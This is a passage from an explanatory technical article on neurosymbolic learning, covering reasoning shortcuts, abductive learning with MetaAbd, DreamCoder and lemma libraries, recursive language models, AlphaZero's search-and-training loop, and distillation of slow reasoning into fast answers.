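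Marconato and colleagues show how to count the possible readings. If one network looks at both photographs together, it can read any pair of digits as the other pair with the same exclusive-or. Each of the four pairs then has two acceptable readings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to read all four, and 15 of them are wrong. If the network has to read each photograph separately and by the same method, the only wrong way left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

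Addition is much safer than exclusive-or when the same network reads each photograph separately. Suppose the network reads the digit d as r(d). For two photographs of the same digit, the correct total requires r(d) + r(d) = 2d, so r(d) must equal d. With exclusive-or, two equal digits always give 0, whatever the network reads, so the same argument can't show that the readings are correct. If one network reads both photographs together, addition has a huge number of shortcuts. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and the network could read each of them as any of the ten and still get the right total, which gives 10¹⁰ possibilities for that total alone.

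The training examples also affect whether the network learns to read the digits correctly. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because the first fixes the 5 and the other digits follow.

In DeepProbLog and similar systems, if the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits unlimited training data perfectly has provably learned the right labels. With limited data, the guarantee is weaker. Marconato and colleagues report a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues for addition with a shared digit reader. For sums of k photographs, it bounds the rate of misread digits by roughly the k-th root of the rate of wrong totals. With two photographs, making wrong totals 100 times rarer lowers the bound on misread digits only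 10-fold, since two misreadings can cancel out.

Shortcuts could be dangerous in a self-driving car. Suppose the car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that confuses the two still makes the car stop at the right times, but its explanation is wrong when it reports a pedestrian as a red light. If engineers move the network to an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive at pedestrians. This example is hypothetical, but Marconato and colleagues cite many experiments in which ordinary training led to shortcuts, including some on dashboard-camera images. They add that nobody knows how common shortcuts are in real applications. Shortcuts do no harm where only the answers matter and nobody reuses or inspects the labels.

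### Remedies and warning signs

Each of the main remedies removes only some shortcuts or requires extra information.

| Remedy | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label some of the hidden concepts | Ties each concept directly to examples | Expensive; ruling out every shortcut may require labels for all combinations |
| Train on several tasks at once | Leaves only readings that fit all the tasks | Needs more answers, and some tasks share a shortcut |
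| Read each object separately | Prevents confusion between objects | Requires an input that splits neatly into objects |
| Make the network redraw the image from its labels | Prevents two digits from sharing one label | Allows swaps, and is hard to do for street scenes |
| Reward the network for using all its labels | Discourages the use of just a few labels | Doesn't guarantee that the labels are right |

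To illustrate training on several tasks, Marconato and colleagues combine sums with products. If photographs of a 4 and a 5 have a sum of 9 and a product of 20, the network can't read them as 3 and 6. They conclude that only the correct reading is left, but if 4 and 5 appear only together, a network that swaps them still gets both answers right. A third task, deciding which digit is larger, would rule out the swap.

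Where a shortcut remains possible, a system can still give a warning. Bears trains five to ten networks together, with a reward for different solutions. In the driving example, the networks' predictions would match for green lights but differ for pedestrians and red lights, so their average would be uncertain where the labels are unreliable. People could then label those cases first.

A single network of the usual kind can't express this uncertainty. Suppose two photographs show 1 and 0, and the exclusive-or is 1. The training data fit both "1, 0" and "0, 1", so a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of 0.5. But DeepProbLog multiplies separate probabilities for the two photographs. If each has a 0.5 chance of being a 1, there is a 0.25 chance that both are, which the exclusive-or rules out. The network can fit the answer perfectly only by being certain of one reading, so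 training pushes it towards certainty even if that reading is wrong. A high probability is then no evidence that the label means what its name suggests. A more recent method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem by using a single network that fills in the labels step by step, and it matches or beats bears in tests of calibration.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on detecting shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the meanings of the network's outputs as unknowns and the rules as constraints on them. In one example, with four digits and a set of addition constraints, swapping 1 and 2 still satisfies every constraint. A quick test is to look for two solutions that differ by such a swap. Finding a pair shows that the rules allow a shortcut, but finding none doesn't rule one out, since a longer rearrangement, such as a rotation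 of three values, might still fit. An answer set program can do the full check and certify that a set of rules has only one solution. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines the algebra behind this approach, in which two shortcuts count as the same failure if a relabelling that maps every solution to a solution also maps one shortcut to the other.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put a program's rules and constraints into a single matrix and found that how a system connects its logic to its network is critical for reducing shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues show that all the standard designs allow the same shortcuts when the network is certain of its labels. The two results are compatible because a design can affect which solution training reaches without changing which solutions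 are possible.

### Correcting the network by abduction

Abductive learning connects the two modules without derivatives. Abduction works backwards from an observation to facts that would explain it. Someone with wet shoes might infer that the grass was wet, and that it rained last night or the sprinkler was on. If they know that it didn't rain, the sprinkler is the only explanation left.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, took the idea from Charles Bowditch's work on Mayan numerals. Bowditch had to identify numbers carved as the heads of gods. He guessed what some of the carvings meant, used the guesses to calculate dates, and compared the results with the dates on the same tablets. He first took one carving for a 9, but the dates didn't match, so he tried numbers with similar-looking signs until the whole calculation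 was consistent.

Their system does much the same with pictures of binary equations, such as 1 + 101 = 110, that people have marked as correct or incorrect. The network starts with random weights, so its first readings are mostly wrong and contradict one another. A search procedure picks out symbols the network may have misread and replaces them with blanks, and a Prolog program looks for symbols that would make the equations consistent. These corrections then serve as labels for training the network. The system is given the rules for how digits form an equation, but not the calculation that "+" stands for.

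In the earlier example, where the total was 3, DeepProbLog counts both explanations, with weights of 0.90 and 0.10. Abductive learning instead chooses the likelier one and trains the network as if somebody had labelled the photographs 1 and 2. The gradient on the first photograph's score is then 0.20 instead of 0.10. This makes learning quicker if the choice is right, but if it is wrong, the network is trained on a false label at full weight.

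### Learning the program as well

Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, combined abductive learning with meta-interpretive learning, the template-filling method behind Metagol. Their system, MetaAbd, receives sequences of photographs x and final answers y. It has to find the network's weights θ, the digit labels z and the program H. With the background knowledge B, the program and labels have to yield the answers:

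B ∪ H ∪ z ⊨ y

Let x, y and z stand for all the training examples together. The natural objective is to choose H and θ so as to maximise

Σ P(y, z | B, x, H, θ)

where the sum runs over the possible labels z. The difficulty is that θ consists of continuous numbers, which small steps can improve, while H is a program, and there is no such thing as a slightly different "add". Dai and Muggleton therefore treat H as a hidden variable like z and maximise over θ alone:

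Σ Σ P(y, H, z | B, x, θ)

The two sums run over programs and labels. Each term splits into three factors:

P(y, H, z | B, x, θ) = P(y | B, H, z) · P(H | B) · P(z | x, θ)

The first factor is 1 if the program derives the right answers from the labels and 0 otherwise. The second is the program's prior probability. The third is the network's probability for the labels, which is the product of its probabilities for each photograph's label. The split assumes that the program's prior doesn't depend on the labels, and that the labels depend only on the photographs and the weights.

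The standard way to handle hidden variables is the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step estimates the hidden variables using the current weights, and the maximisation step improves the weights using those estimates. A full expectation step would weigh every combination of program and labels. MetaAbd keeps only the best one it finds:

1. It proposes a program H, built from the templates and the background knowledge.
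2. It uses H and the answers to abduce possible labels z, which excludes all labels that would give a wrong answer.
3. It scores each pair by P(H | B) · P(z | x, θ) and keeps the pair with the highest score.
4. It trains the network on the labels in that pair, then returns to the first step.

The prior favours short programs. For a program of size c, it is

P(H | B) = 6 / (πc)²

so a program that is twice as long has a quarter of the prior probability. The labels that go with it have to be four times as probable to make up for this.

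In one example, the inputs are photographs of a 1 and a 3, and the answer is 4. A barely trained network gives the first photograph a probability of 0.4 of being a 1 and 0.3 of being a 2. For the second it gives 0.3 to 3, 0.2 to 2 and 0.1 to 4, and it spreads the rest evenly over the other digits. If the program is "add", the most probable labels that give 4 are 1 and 3, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If it is "multiply", they are 2 and 2, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The two programs are equally long, so MetaAbd chooses "add", whose labels are more probable, and trains the network to read the photographs as a 1 and a 3.

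A single example can easily mislead, though. The digits 1, 2 and 3 have a sum and a product of 6. If the network misreads them as 2, 2 and 3, a program that multiplies just the last two digits also fits. Mistakes in the labels can therefore lead to a wrong program, which then produces more wrong labels. The main protection is requiring one program to fit many examples.

Learning the program can also create shortcuts that a known program would rule out. If the program is known to be "and", two photographs of a 1 give the answer 1, which forces a shared digit reader to learn the correct labels. A system that also has to find the program could read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, learn "neither label is 1" instead, and still get every answer right. Only the choice of background knowledge or a preference for shorter programs could exclude this solution.

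### Why the program comes first

MetaAbd picks a candidate program before it chooses the labels. An ordinary rule learner would start with the labels, but five photographs of digits have 100,000 possible sets of labels, and most of them fit no sensible program. Given a program and the answer, far fewer sets are possible. If the program adds the digits and the answer is 15, there are 3,246. If it multiplies them, there are only 20, since the digits have to be 3, 5 and three 1s in some order.

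The program also helps with photographs that the network can't classify. Suppose that three digits add up to 6 and the network classifies the first two as 2 and 3 with high confidence. The third must then be a 1, which gives the network a training label for an ambiguous photograph. MetaAbd passes such equations to a constraint solver, which finds the digits that satisfy them. MetaAbd also abandons any attempted proof as soon as its probability drops below that of the best solution so far.

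Dai and Muggleton tried both orders on the addition task and found that proposing the program first took far fewer logical inference steps. The number of templates had little effect on search time. In the worst case, with an untrained network, the search took 1.52 seconds per batch with three templates and 1.57 seconds with nine. The theoretical bound for rule learning grows steeply by contrast, but the target programs here are very short.

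### Sums and products of handwritten digits

The main experiments used 3,000 training sequences of two to five photographed digits, each labelled only with its sum or product. For both tasks, MetaAbd had the same background knowledge, which consisted of basic operations for addition, multiplication and equality, along with operations on lists. It had to discover how to apply one operation repeatedly. To add a list, for instance, a program can replace the first two numbers with their sum and repeat until one number is left. This takes only two rules, which have the same recursive form as the definition of "ancestor".

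The test sequences for sums had up to 100 digits. Dai and Muggleton compared MetaAbd with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. They also compared it with an LSTM that had a built-in unit for addition and subtraction, and with DeepProbLog, which received the complete program and only had to train the network. The results are averages over five runs.

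| System | Digits read correctly | Error in sum, 5 digits | Error in sum, 10 digits | Error in sum, 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.8% | 15.3 | 44.3 | 449.8 |
| LSTM with arithmetic unit | 7.0% | 6.1 | 29.9 | 435.4 |
| DeepProbLog | Training unfinished after 72 hours | – | – | – |
| MetaAbd | 95.3% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| MetaAbd, starting from ten labelled digits | 98.1% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

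An error of 6.6 is small for a sum that averages about 450. At an accuracy of 95.3%, the network misreads about five of the 100 digits, and some of these errors cancel out. The learned program itself works equally well at any length.

The LSTM's error of about 450 is what a system would get by always answering zero. A system that ignored the photographs and answered 4.5 times their number would have an error of only about 23. So the LSTM failed completely on long sequences, and beating it by a factor of nearly 70 is little evidence of how MetaAbd compares with a good network. The baselines also included no transformer, only small recurrent networks of a type that transformers have since largely replaced.

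In the product task, the test sequences had up to 15 digits and no zeros. MetaAbd read 97.7% of the digits correctly and again had much lower errors than the LSTMs. DeepProbLog finished training and read 93.6% correctly, but it could not complete the test within 72 hours. Dai and Muggleton blame the enormous number of cases that a recursive program creates for its solver. Keeping running totals would make the calculation quick for sums, so the timeout on that task reflects the limits of a general-purpose solver, not the time needed to consider every combination of digits.

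MetaAbd can fail if its first labels are bad, which is a risk because an untrained network gives almost random probabilities. The algorithm can then get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. This happened more often with sums than with products, because many more sets of digits fit a given sum. Dai and Muggleton therefore tried starting with a network that had been trained on one labelled example of each digit. It read only 20–35% of digits correctly at first, but this raised the final accuracy on the addition task from 95.3% to 98.1%. It made almost no difference on products. The same pretraining raised the digit accuracy of the LSTM with the arithmetic unit to 49.8%, but its error on 100 digits was still 426, so poor digit reading doesn't explain the whole failure.

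### Other ways to obtain the program

The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues described in 2021, represents the weights of a simple binary network as logical statements, so one solver can search for the weights and the rules together. According to Dai and Muggleton, it can learn recursive theories and invent one-argument predicates, but the combined search is very hard. For noisy images such as handwritten digits, it still needs a pre-trained network. MetaAbd avoids the combined search by leaving the weights to ordinary network training.

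In some systems from 2026, a language model writes the program before training, so training doesn't have to search for one. The theories for questions about images are one example, but they were tested without the network. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, trained networks with the rules. A language model turns a description in ordinary English, such as "the car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear", into a logical formula. If the formula contains a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again.

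The formula then goes into a layer on top of the network, which sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the others. For example, if the network gives a forbidden combination a probability of 0.2, the layer divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8. A formula that is too loose lets some invalid answers through, but one that is too strict is often worse because it rules out some correct answers, even when the image is clear.

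Bortolotti and colleagues found that strong language models often write formulas close to those of human experts, but that their success depends on how detailed the description is. If the syntax is valid, mistakes in the formula may have little effect on the final predictions. But the experiment gives the language model every variable's name and meaning, so it doesn't test whether the neural network attaches the right meaning to each one. A perfect formula would not prevent a reasoning shortcut, just as the correct rule about stopping for pedestrians and red lights did not.

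AbdAlmageed (2026), in *SoftReason*, proposes the opposite solution, in which the rules themselves become adjustable numbers. SoftReason stores a probability for every possible fact that links two entities, such as a person in a photograph and a city. It combines facts in the same way as the chain template. But instead of choosing one predicate for each blank, it uses a weighted mixture of all of them, and training adjusts the weights. At each step it adds newly derived facts to the old ones by

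new F = 1 − (1 − F)(1 − T)

where F is the current probability of a fact and T is the probability that the latest step gives it. If F is 0.3 and T is 0.5, the new probability is 0.65.

Every part of this calculation is differentiable, so the network and the rules can learn together without a search over programs. But a person can read and check the resulting mixture of predicates as a rule only if training happens to put nearly all the weight on one predicate for each blank. SoftReason also repeats its reasoning step a preset number of times. Unless that number grows with the problem, SoftReason is a reactive module by the test of counting steps, whereas the two-rule program that MetaAbd learned from sequences of at most five digits can process sequences of 100.

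## Recursive combination of the two kinds of module

The program that MetaAbd learned for adding digits is recursive because it reduces the sum of a long list to the sum of a shorter one. Researchers also call a whole system recursive when it uses one learned module as a building block for the next, when a network calls a program that calls the network again, or when a network guides a search and then learns from what the search finds. Each can exist without the others, although some systems combine them.

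### Building on a learned module

Dai and Muggleton tested reuse by having MetaAbd learn to sort. Each example contained photographs of different digits and their ranks, counting from the largest, but no labels identifying the digits. For a 5, a 9 and a 4, the ranks are 2, 1 and 3.

MetaAbd started with an easier task, learning what it means for a list to be sorted. Fewer than 20 of the training sequences were already in order, and it used these as examples. It learned the recursive rule that a list is sorted if its first two photographs are in the right order and the rest of the list is sorted. A network determines whether two photographs are in the right order. It learned to do this together with the rule, without being told that the relation was "greater than".

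After five passes through the data, the rule and the network became background knowledge for the main task, with the rule fixed and the network still learning. With "sorted" available, the sorting program only has to rearrange the photographs and check whether the result is sorted. This is impractical for long lists, since even seven photographs have 5,040 arrangements. Dai and Muggleton chose this method to match NeuralSort, a neural method that has an approximation of the same procedure built in. All the systems trained on sequences of five photographs.

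| Sequences sorted entirely correctly | 3 photographs | 5 photographs | 7 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAbd | 96.3% | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| NeuralSort (better version) | 95.5% | 88.3% | 80.5% |
| Neural Logic Machine | 18.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

A sorted list of seven has six neighbouring pairs. A network that judged each pair correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole list right about 89% of the time. For lists of three and five, the figures would be 96% and 92%. MetaAbd's results are close to all three, so the rule probably works equally well at any length and the errors come from the network. MetaAbd's lead over NeuralSort is smaller when the score counts individual ranks. At length seven, MetaAbd got 93.6% of them right and NeuralSort got 92.4%.

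The reuse worked, but Dai and Muggleton planned it by choosing the easier task, selecting its examples and deciding when to move on. A system that builds on its own results without such help has to select which ones to keep.

### A library that grows by itself

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, made this decision a matter of compression. DreamCoder receives a collection of small programming tasks, each with a few examples, and repeats three phases:

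1. While "awake", it searches for a program that solves each task. A network looks at the examples and suggests which functions in the library are likely to help.
2. While "asleep", it looks for fragments that the successful programs share and adds the most useful ones to the library.
3. It then "dreams". It creates new tasks by running random programs built from the library, solves them, and trains the network on these solutions and on those from the waking phase.

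For a task x and a library L, the search looks for the program ρ that maximises

P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)

On most tasks, the first factor is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 if it doesn't. The second is larger for programs that are short when written with the library. A new function joins the library if it reduces the total length of the library and all the programs together. Suppose five programs contain the same ten-symbol fragment, which takes up 50 symbols. As a library function, it would take up ten symbols for its definition and one for each use, or 15 altogether. If the fragment occurred in only one program, making it a library function would take up 11 symbols instead of ten, so it isn't added.

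A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number both apply an operation to each element, but this shared fragment can be hard to see when both programs use only basic instructions. DreamCoder finds it by rewriting the programs in equivalent ways. These two programs have about 10¹⁴ rewritings, which DreamCoder can search in minutes because it stores only one copy of any part they share.

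On list-processing tasks, DreamCoder first learned a function that keeps only the elements that meet a condition. It used that function to define the maximum of a list, then used the maximum to define the nth largest element. It could then sort a list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written with only the original instructions, the same program has 32 calls, and finding it by trying programs one by one would take more than 10⁷² years.

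A larger library also adds choices to the search, a problem that rule learners have when given too much background knowledge. Search time grows roughly as bᵈ, where b is the number of plausible functions at each point and d is the length of the program. With 10 functions and 32 calls, there are 10³² possibilities. If a library raised b to 30 but cut d to 5, there would be about 24 million. If the network then narrowed the choice to five functions at each point, only 3,125 would remain. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why DreamCoder needs both a library to shorten programs and a network to narrow the choices.

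In tests of DreamCoder, removing either part reduced the number of new tasks it solved. Given ten minutes per problem, the full system solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, after first building operations on vectors. DreamCoder needs much more computation when it starts with less built-in knowledge. Starting from little more than recursion, it took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 exercises from introductory programming courses.

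### Stored lemmas that nobody uses

Language models can write library functions without a long search, and several teams built systems that store these functions for later use. In mathematics, the equivalent of a library function is a lemma, a small result that helps prove larger ones. LEGO-Prover, the best-known of these systems, kept a growing collection of lemmas and appeared to prove more theorems because of it.

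*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) found that LEGO-Prover and a similar system almost never used a stored item more than once. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined 189 successful proofs written with GPT-4o-mini. LEGO-Prover had offered the model 583 stored lemmas, and none of them appeared word for word in more than one proof. The team also found no signs that the model adapted the same lemma for several proofs.

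The apparent benefit came from extra computation. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method with no library. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, the simpler method solved 35.9% of the problems with GPT-4o-mini, while LEGO-Prover solved 17.5%. With stronger models, the two performed about equally.

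Xujie Si, one of these critics, later helped build a library that does better. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts DreamCoder's cycle to proving theorems. In the wake phase, the system breaks hard theorems into intermediate results and proves them. In the sleep phase, it groups similar results, has a language model propose more general lemmas for each group, and keeps those it can prove. It also discards the least-used lemmas, so the library stays below 100 lemmas. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design in turn and counted how many of 154 inequalities each version could prove.

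| Version of DreamProver | Inequalities proved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 104 |
| Without repeated cycles | 76 |
| Without repeated cycles or grouping | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| Lemmas retrieved by similarity, as in LEGO-Prover | 61 |

Without grouping, the library filled up with overly specific lemmas, and results were slightly worse than with no library. In the complete version, proofs of new inequalities used 35 of the 41 lemmas, 93 times in total. Reuse was weaker in number theory, where proofs used 29 of the 75 lemmas only 37 times in total, so most of the 29 were used just once. But the lemmas came from separate training problems, so even a lemma used once carried over from training to a new theorem.

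*VeriBase* (2026) extends the idea to software verification. Here the library needs both useful pieces of code and theorems about what they do, so that later proofs can rely on the code.

### Networks inside programs inside networks

In a nested design, the modules call one another while they work on the same task, whereas a library function is finished before the next task begins. In a 2020 lecture, *The Third AI Summer*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz described six ways to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. The six ways differ in what passes between the two parts and which one controls the other.

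| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go into a network and symbols come out | A network that translates sentences |
| A symbolic program calls a network | A Go program whose search uses a network to judge positions |
| A network turns raw input into symbols for a program | A digit reader followed by an adding program |
| A symbolic program produces a network's training examples | A network that learns to integrate from equations solved by an algebra program |
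| Rules determine the structure of a network | Logic Tensor Networks |
| A network calls a symbolic reasoner while it works | A language model that writes and runs code |

Kautz wrote the second design as Symbolic[Neuro] and the last as Neuro[Symbolic], with the calling module outside the brackets. He thought Neuro[Symbolic] had the most potential. The categories can overlap. In DeepProbLog's version of the digit-adding machine, the solver calls the network, although the machine looks like a simple pipeline from network to program.

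The design becomes recursive when the inner module can call the outer one. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system of this kind for handling very long texts. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, about 272,000 tokens for GPT-5, and they often make more mistakes well before that limit. A recursive language model works in a programming environment where the text is stored in a variable, and it receives only the text's length and first few words. It then writes code to search the text, split it up and send pieces to other copies of a model. The results are stored in further variables. The model receives a shortened version of anything the code prints, writes more code, and continues until it declares an answer.

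*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursive calls as a stack of frames. Each call opens a new frame that contains only the text for its subproblem. When the call ends, its frame closes and only the answer goes back to the frame below. The model therefore doesn't read the intermediate steps of one subproblem while working on another.

In one example run, the question described a festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who had won the beauty pageant in its thirteenth year. The answer was somewhere in 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times GPT-5's input limit.

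- GPT-5 writes code that searches every document for words such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", along with the names of likely stews and towns. A promising passage turns up in one document.
  - The code sends the passage to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, which returns a name.
  - The code sends it again and asks for the year, whether it was the thirteenth festival, and the winner's full name.
  - The code sends this second reply to GPT-5-mini, which removes the winner's middle name.
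- GPT-5 returns the first and last names, which are correct.

The run cost 7.9 cents. Most of the saving came from an ordinary keyword search, because no model processed the bulk of the documents. GPT-5 produced good keywords partly because it already had some information about regional stews.

This tree has a depth of 1, since the models that receive pieces of text can't call other models. At depth 2, each of those models has its own programming environment and can call others. At depth 0, the main model can write code but can't call any other model. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on four kinds of question. In "counting" questions, the model must work out, for instance, which of two categories is more common in a long list of unlabelled items. In "pairs" questions, it must find every pair of users whose items meet some condition.

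| Score and average cost | Questions about code | Searching 1,000 documents | Counting | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
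| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

For questions about code and for document search, most of the gain comes from keeping the text in a variable. On document search, an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94.0, slightly better than any recursive version. Recursion helps most when the answer depends on nearly every line. The same coding agent scored 4.8 on questions about pairs, where the recursive system could use a model to classify the items in batches and code to combine the users. There were only 20 of these questions, so the exact differences between recursion depths are uncertain.

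Costs also varied widely between runs. The typical run cost less than asking GPT-5 directly, but in a few runs the system had trouble finding an answer, and those cost far more. For counting at depth 2, the standard deviation was $3.25, three times the average cost.

Deeper recursion didn't help Qwen3-Coder, an open model that is weaker at programming. Its average score over the four tasks fell from 43 at depth 0 to 41 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, which deeper recursion passed on to more calls. In one run on the pairs task, Qwen3-Coder built a complete list of pairs in its first round, then repeated the process several times. It finally ignored the stored list and wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

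### Search that trains the network that guides it

In mutual training, each module improves the other, whereas nested calls leave both unchanged. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced one version, expert iteration, in 2017 and compared it with Kahneman's two systems. A network, the apprentice, suggests moves in a single pass. A tree search, the expert, uses those suggestions to look ahead and usually finds better moves. The network then learns to reproduce the expert's moves, and its better suggestions let the next search look further. The method learned the board game Hex without training on human games and beat a former champion program.

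AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented the same year, used a similar loop for chess, shogi and Go. Its network takes a position and returns a probability p(a) for each move a, along with a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. The search starts from the current position and runs several hundred simulations. At each position on the way, a simulation picks the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

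Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, N(a) is the number of times they tried it, and N is the total number of tries. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value updates the averages along the path. AlphaZero uses the share of simulations that chose each move as a target, π(a).

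Suppose a position allows two moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The search runs 100 simulations and finds that A soon loses a piece. With c = 1, the search ends with 25 visits to A and 75 to B if B's average value is about 0.18 higher than A's. The target probabilities are then 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, instead of the network's original 0.6 and 0.4.

AlphaZero trains on its own games with the loss

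(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted value with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's probabilities with the target. The third penalizes large weights θ. In the example, the second term is 0.81 before training and would be 0.56 if the network matched the target exactly. Its derivative with respect to a move's score is p(a) − π(a), or 0.35 for A and −0.35 for B. If training lowered A's score by 0.35 and raised B's by the same amount, the network would give B a probability of 0.57 and A 0.43. The next search from a similar position would waste fewer simulations on A.

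Search can improve on the network that guides it because later positions are often easier to judge. In chess, a network may overrate a move that loses a piece but score the position accurately two moves later, once the piece is gone. The program also applies the rules of the game, so it scores checkmate exactly.

Starting with only the rules, AlphaZero used this loop to overtake the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. Search remained essential even after training. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version for Go, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone. The searchless chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also learned from a search program, Stockfish, but in a single round, and the network was not used to improve Stockfish in turn.

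DreamCoder's network and program search form the same kind of loop. The network guides the search for programs, and the programs it finds become the network's training examples.

### Turning deliberation into habit

Programs learned to reproduce the results of deliberation long before AlphaZero. Soar, a computer model of the mind that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began to develop in the early 1980s, does this with rules. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it reaches an impasse and works on the problem in a separate workspace. Once it has a result, a process called chunking traces which facts the result depended on and writes a new rule that produces the result directly from those facts. The next time those facts occur, the rule fires immediately.

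For example, Kowalski's passenger might work out that a fire on a train calls for pressing the alarm button. The new rule's conditions would include the fire and the train but not the colour of the seats, because the reasoning didn't use it. One experience is enough to create a chunk, and its conditions show when it applies. AlphaZero's network needed millions of games, but it can also evaluate positions that only resemble those it has seen. Adding chunks can slow a system down, because some have conditions that take a long time to check.

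Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to do the same for language models without being given the correct answers. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions with a slow method, kept the answers that passed a consistency test, and trained the model to give those answers directly.

The clearest success was on a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several words. It solved 30.0% of these puzzles directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. Yu and colleagues ran this slower method eight times per question and trained the model on the most common answer. The distilled model solved 98.0%, far more than the slow method itself. Without selecting the most common answer, it reached 87.5%. Training on the most common of the model's quick answers instead gave 69.5%. So much of the improvement came from training on consistent answers to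 this type of question, and the slow method added the rest.

On puzzles about coin flips, distillation kept nearly all of the slow method's gain in accuracy. Accuracy was 56.1% with quick answers, 77.2% with the slow method and 75.7% after distillation. Distillation also worked on questions containing a misleading opinion, which the slow method removes by rewriting the question before answering. Another slow method judges which of two replies is better by scoring them on several criteria, which takes five to six times the usual computation. The distilled judge wrote only four tokens and agreed with people more often than the slow judge did.

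The method failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the distilled model did poorly at every setting. The slow method was an ordinary chain of thought, and the training data contained only final answers. The experiment can't separate two possible reasons for the failure. Only 56.8% of the answers the model trained on were correct, and each problem needs a different series of calculations, which the model would have to carry out without writing anything down.

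Later work suggests that the type of model matters. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) reports that models trained to reason at length can absorb their own reasoning and then solve hard problems with almost as little computation as a model that answers quickly. Ordinary language models collapse when trained on their own reasoning instead of another model's.

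Reasoning that uses less compute can still be deliberative, however. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote about 17,600 tokens per answer with thinking turned on and still wrote about 3,700 with it turned off. Judged by the number of steps, the model was deliberating in both modes.

Distillation can also teach a model how to deliberate. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 recursive runs by a much larger model. After training, it scored a median of 28% higher on their four tasks when used as a recursive model, although the training runs came from different tasks. It was also more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes in its code.

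### What keeps a loop from drifting

A loop that feeds on its own results can amplify errors as easily as skill. A vote among a model's own answers, as Yu and colleagues used, is a good example. Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a, and then trains on the majority of three independent answers. The majority is right with probability

a²(3 − 2a)

If training reproduces that accuracy, a model that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 over three rounds, while one that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20. This happens because the vote reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. Voting can still help a model that is right less than half the time if its wrong answers differ from one another, which probably explains the success with last letters.

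AlphaZero has a better signal, because the result of a game doesn't depend on what the network predicts. DreamProver's proof checker similarly guarantees that its lemmas are true, though not that they are useful. But even a perfect signal covers only the cases that come up in the loop. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned from games against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games by steering into unusual positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly.

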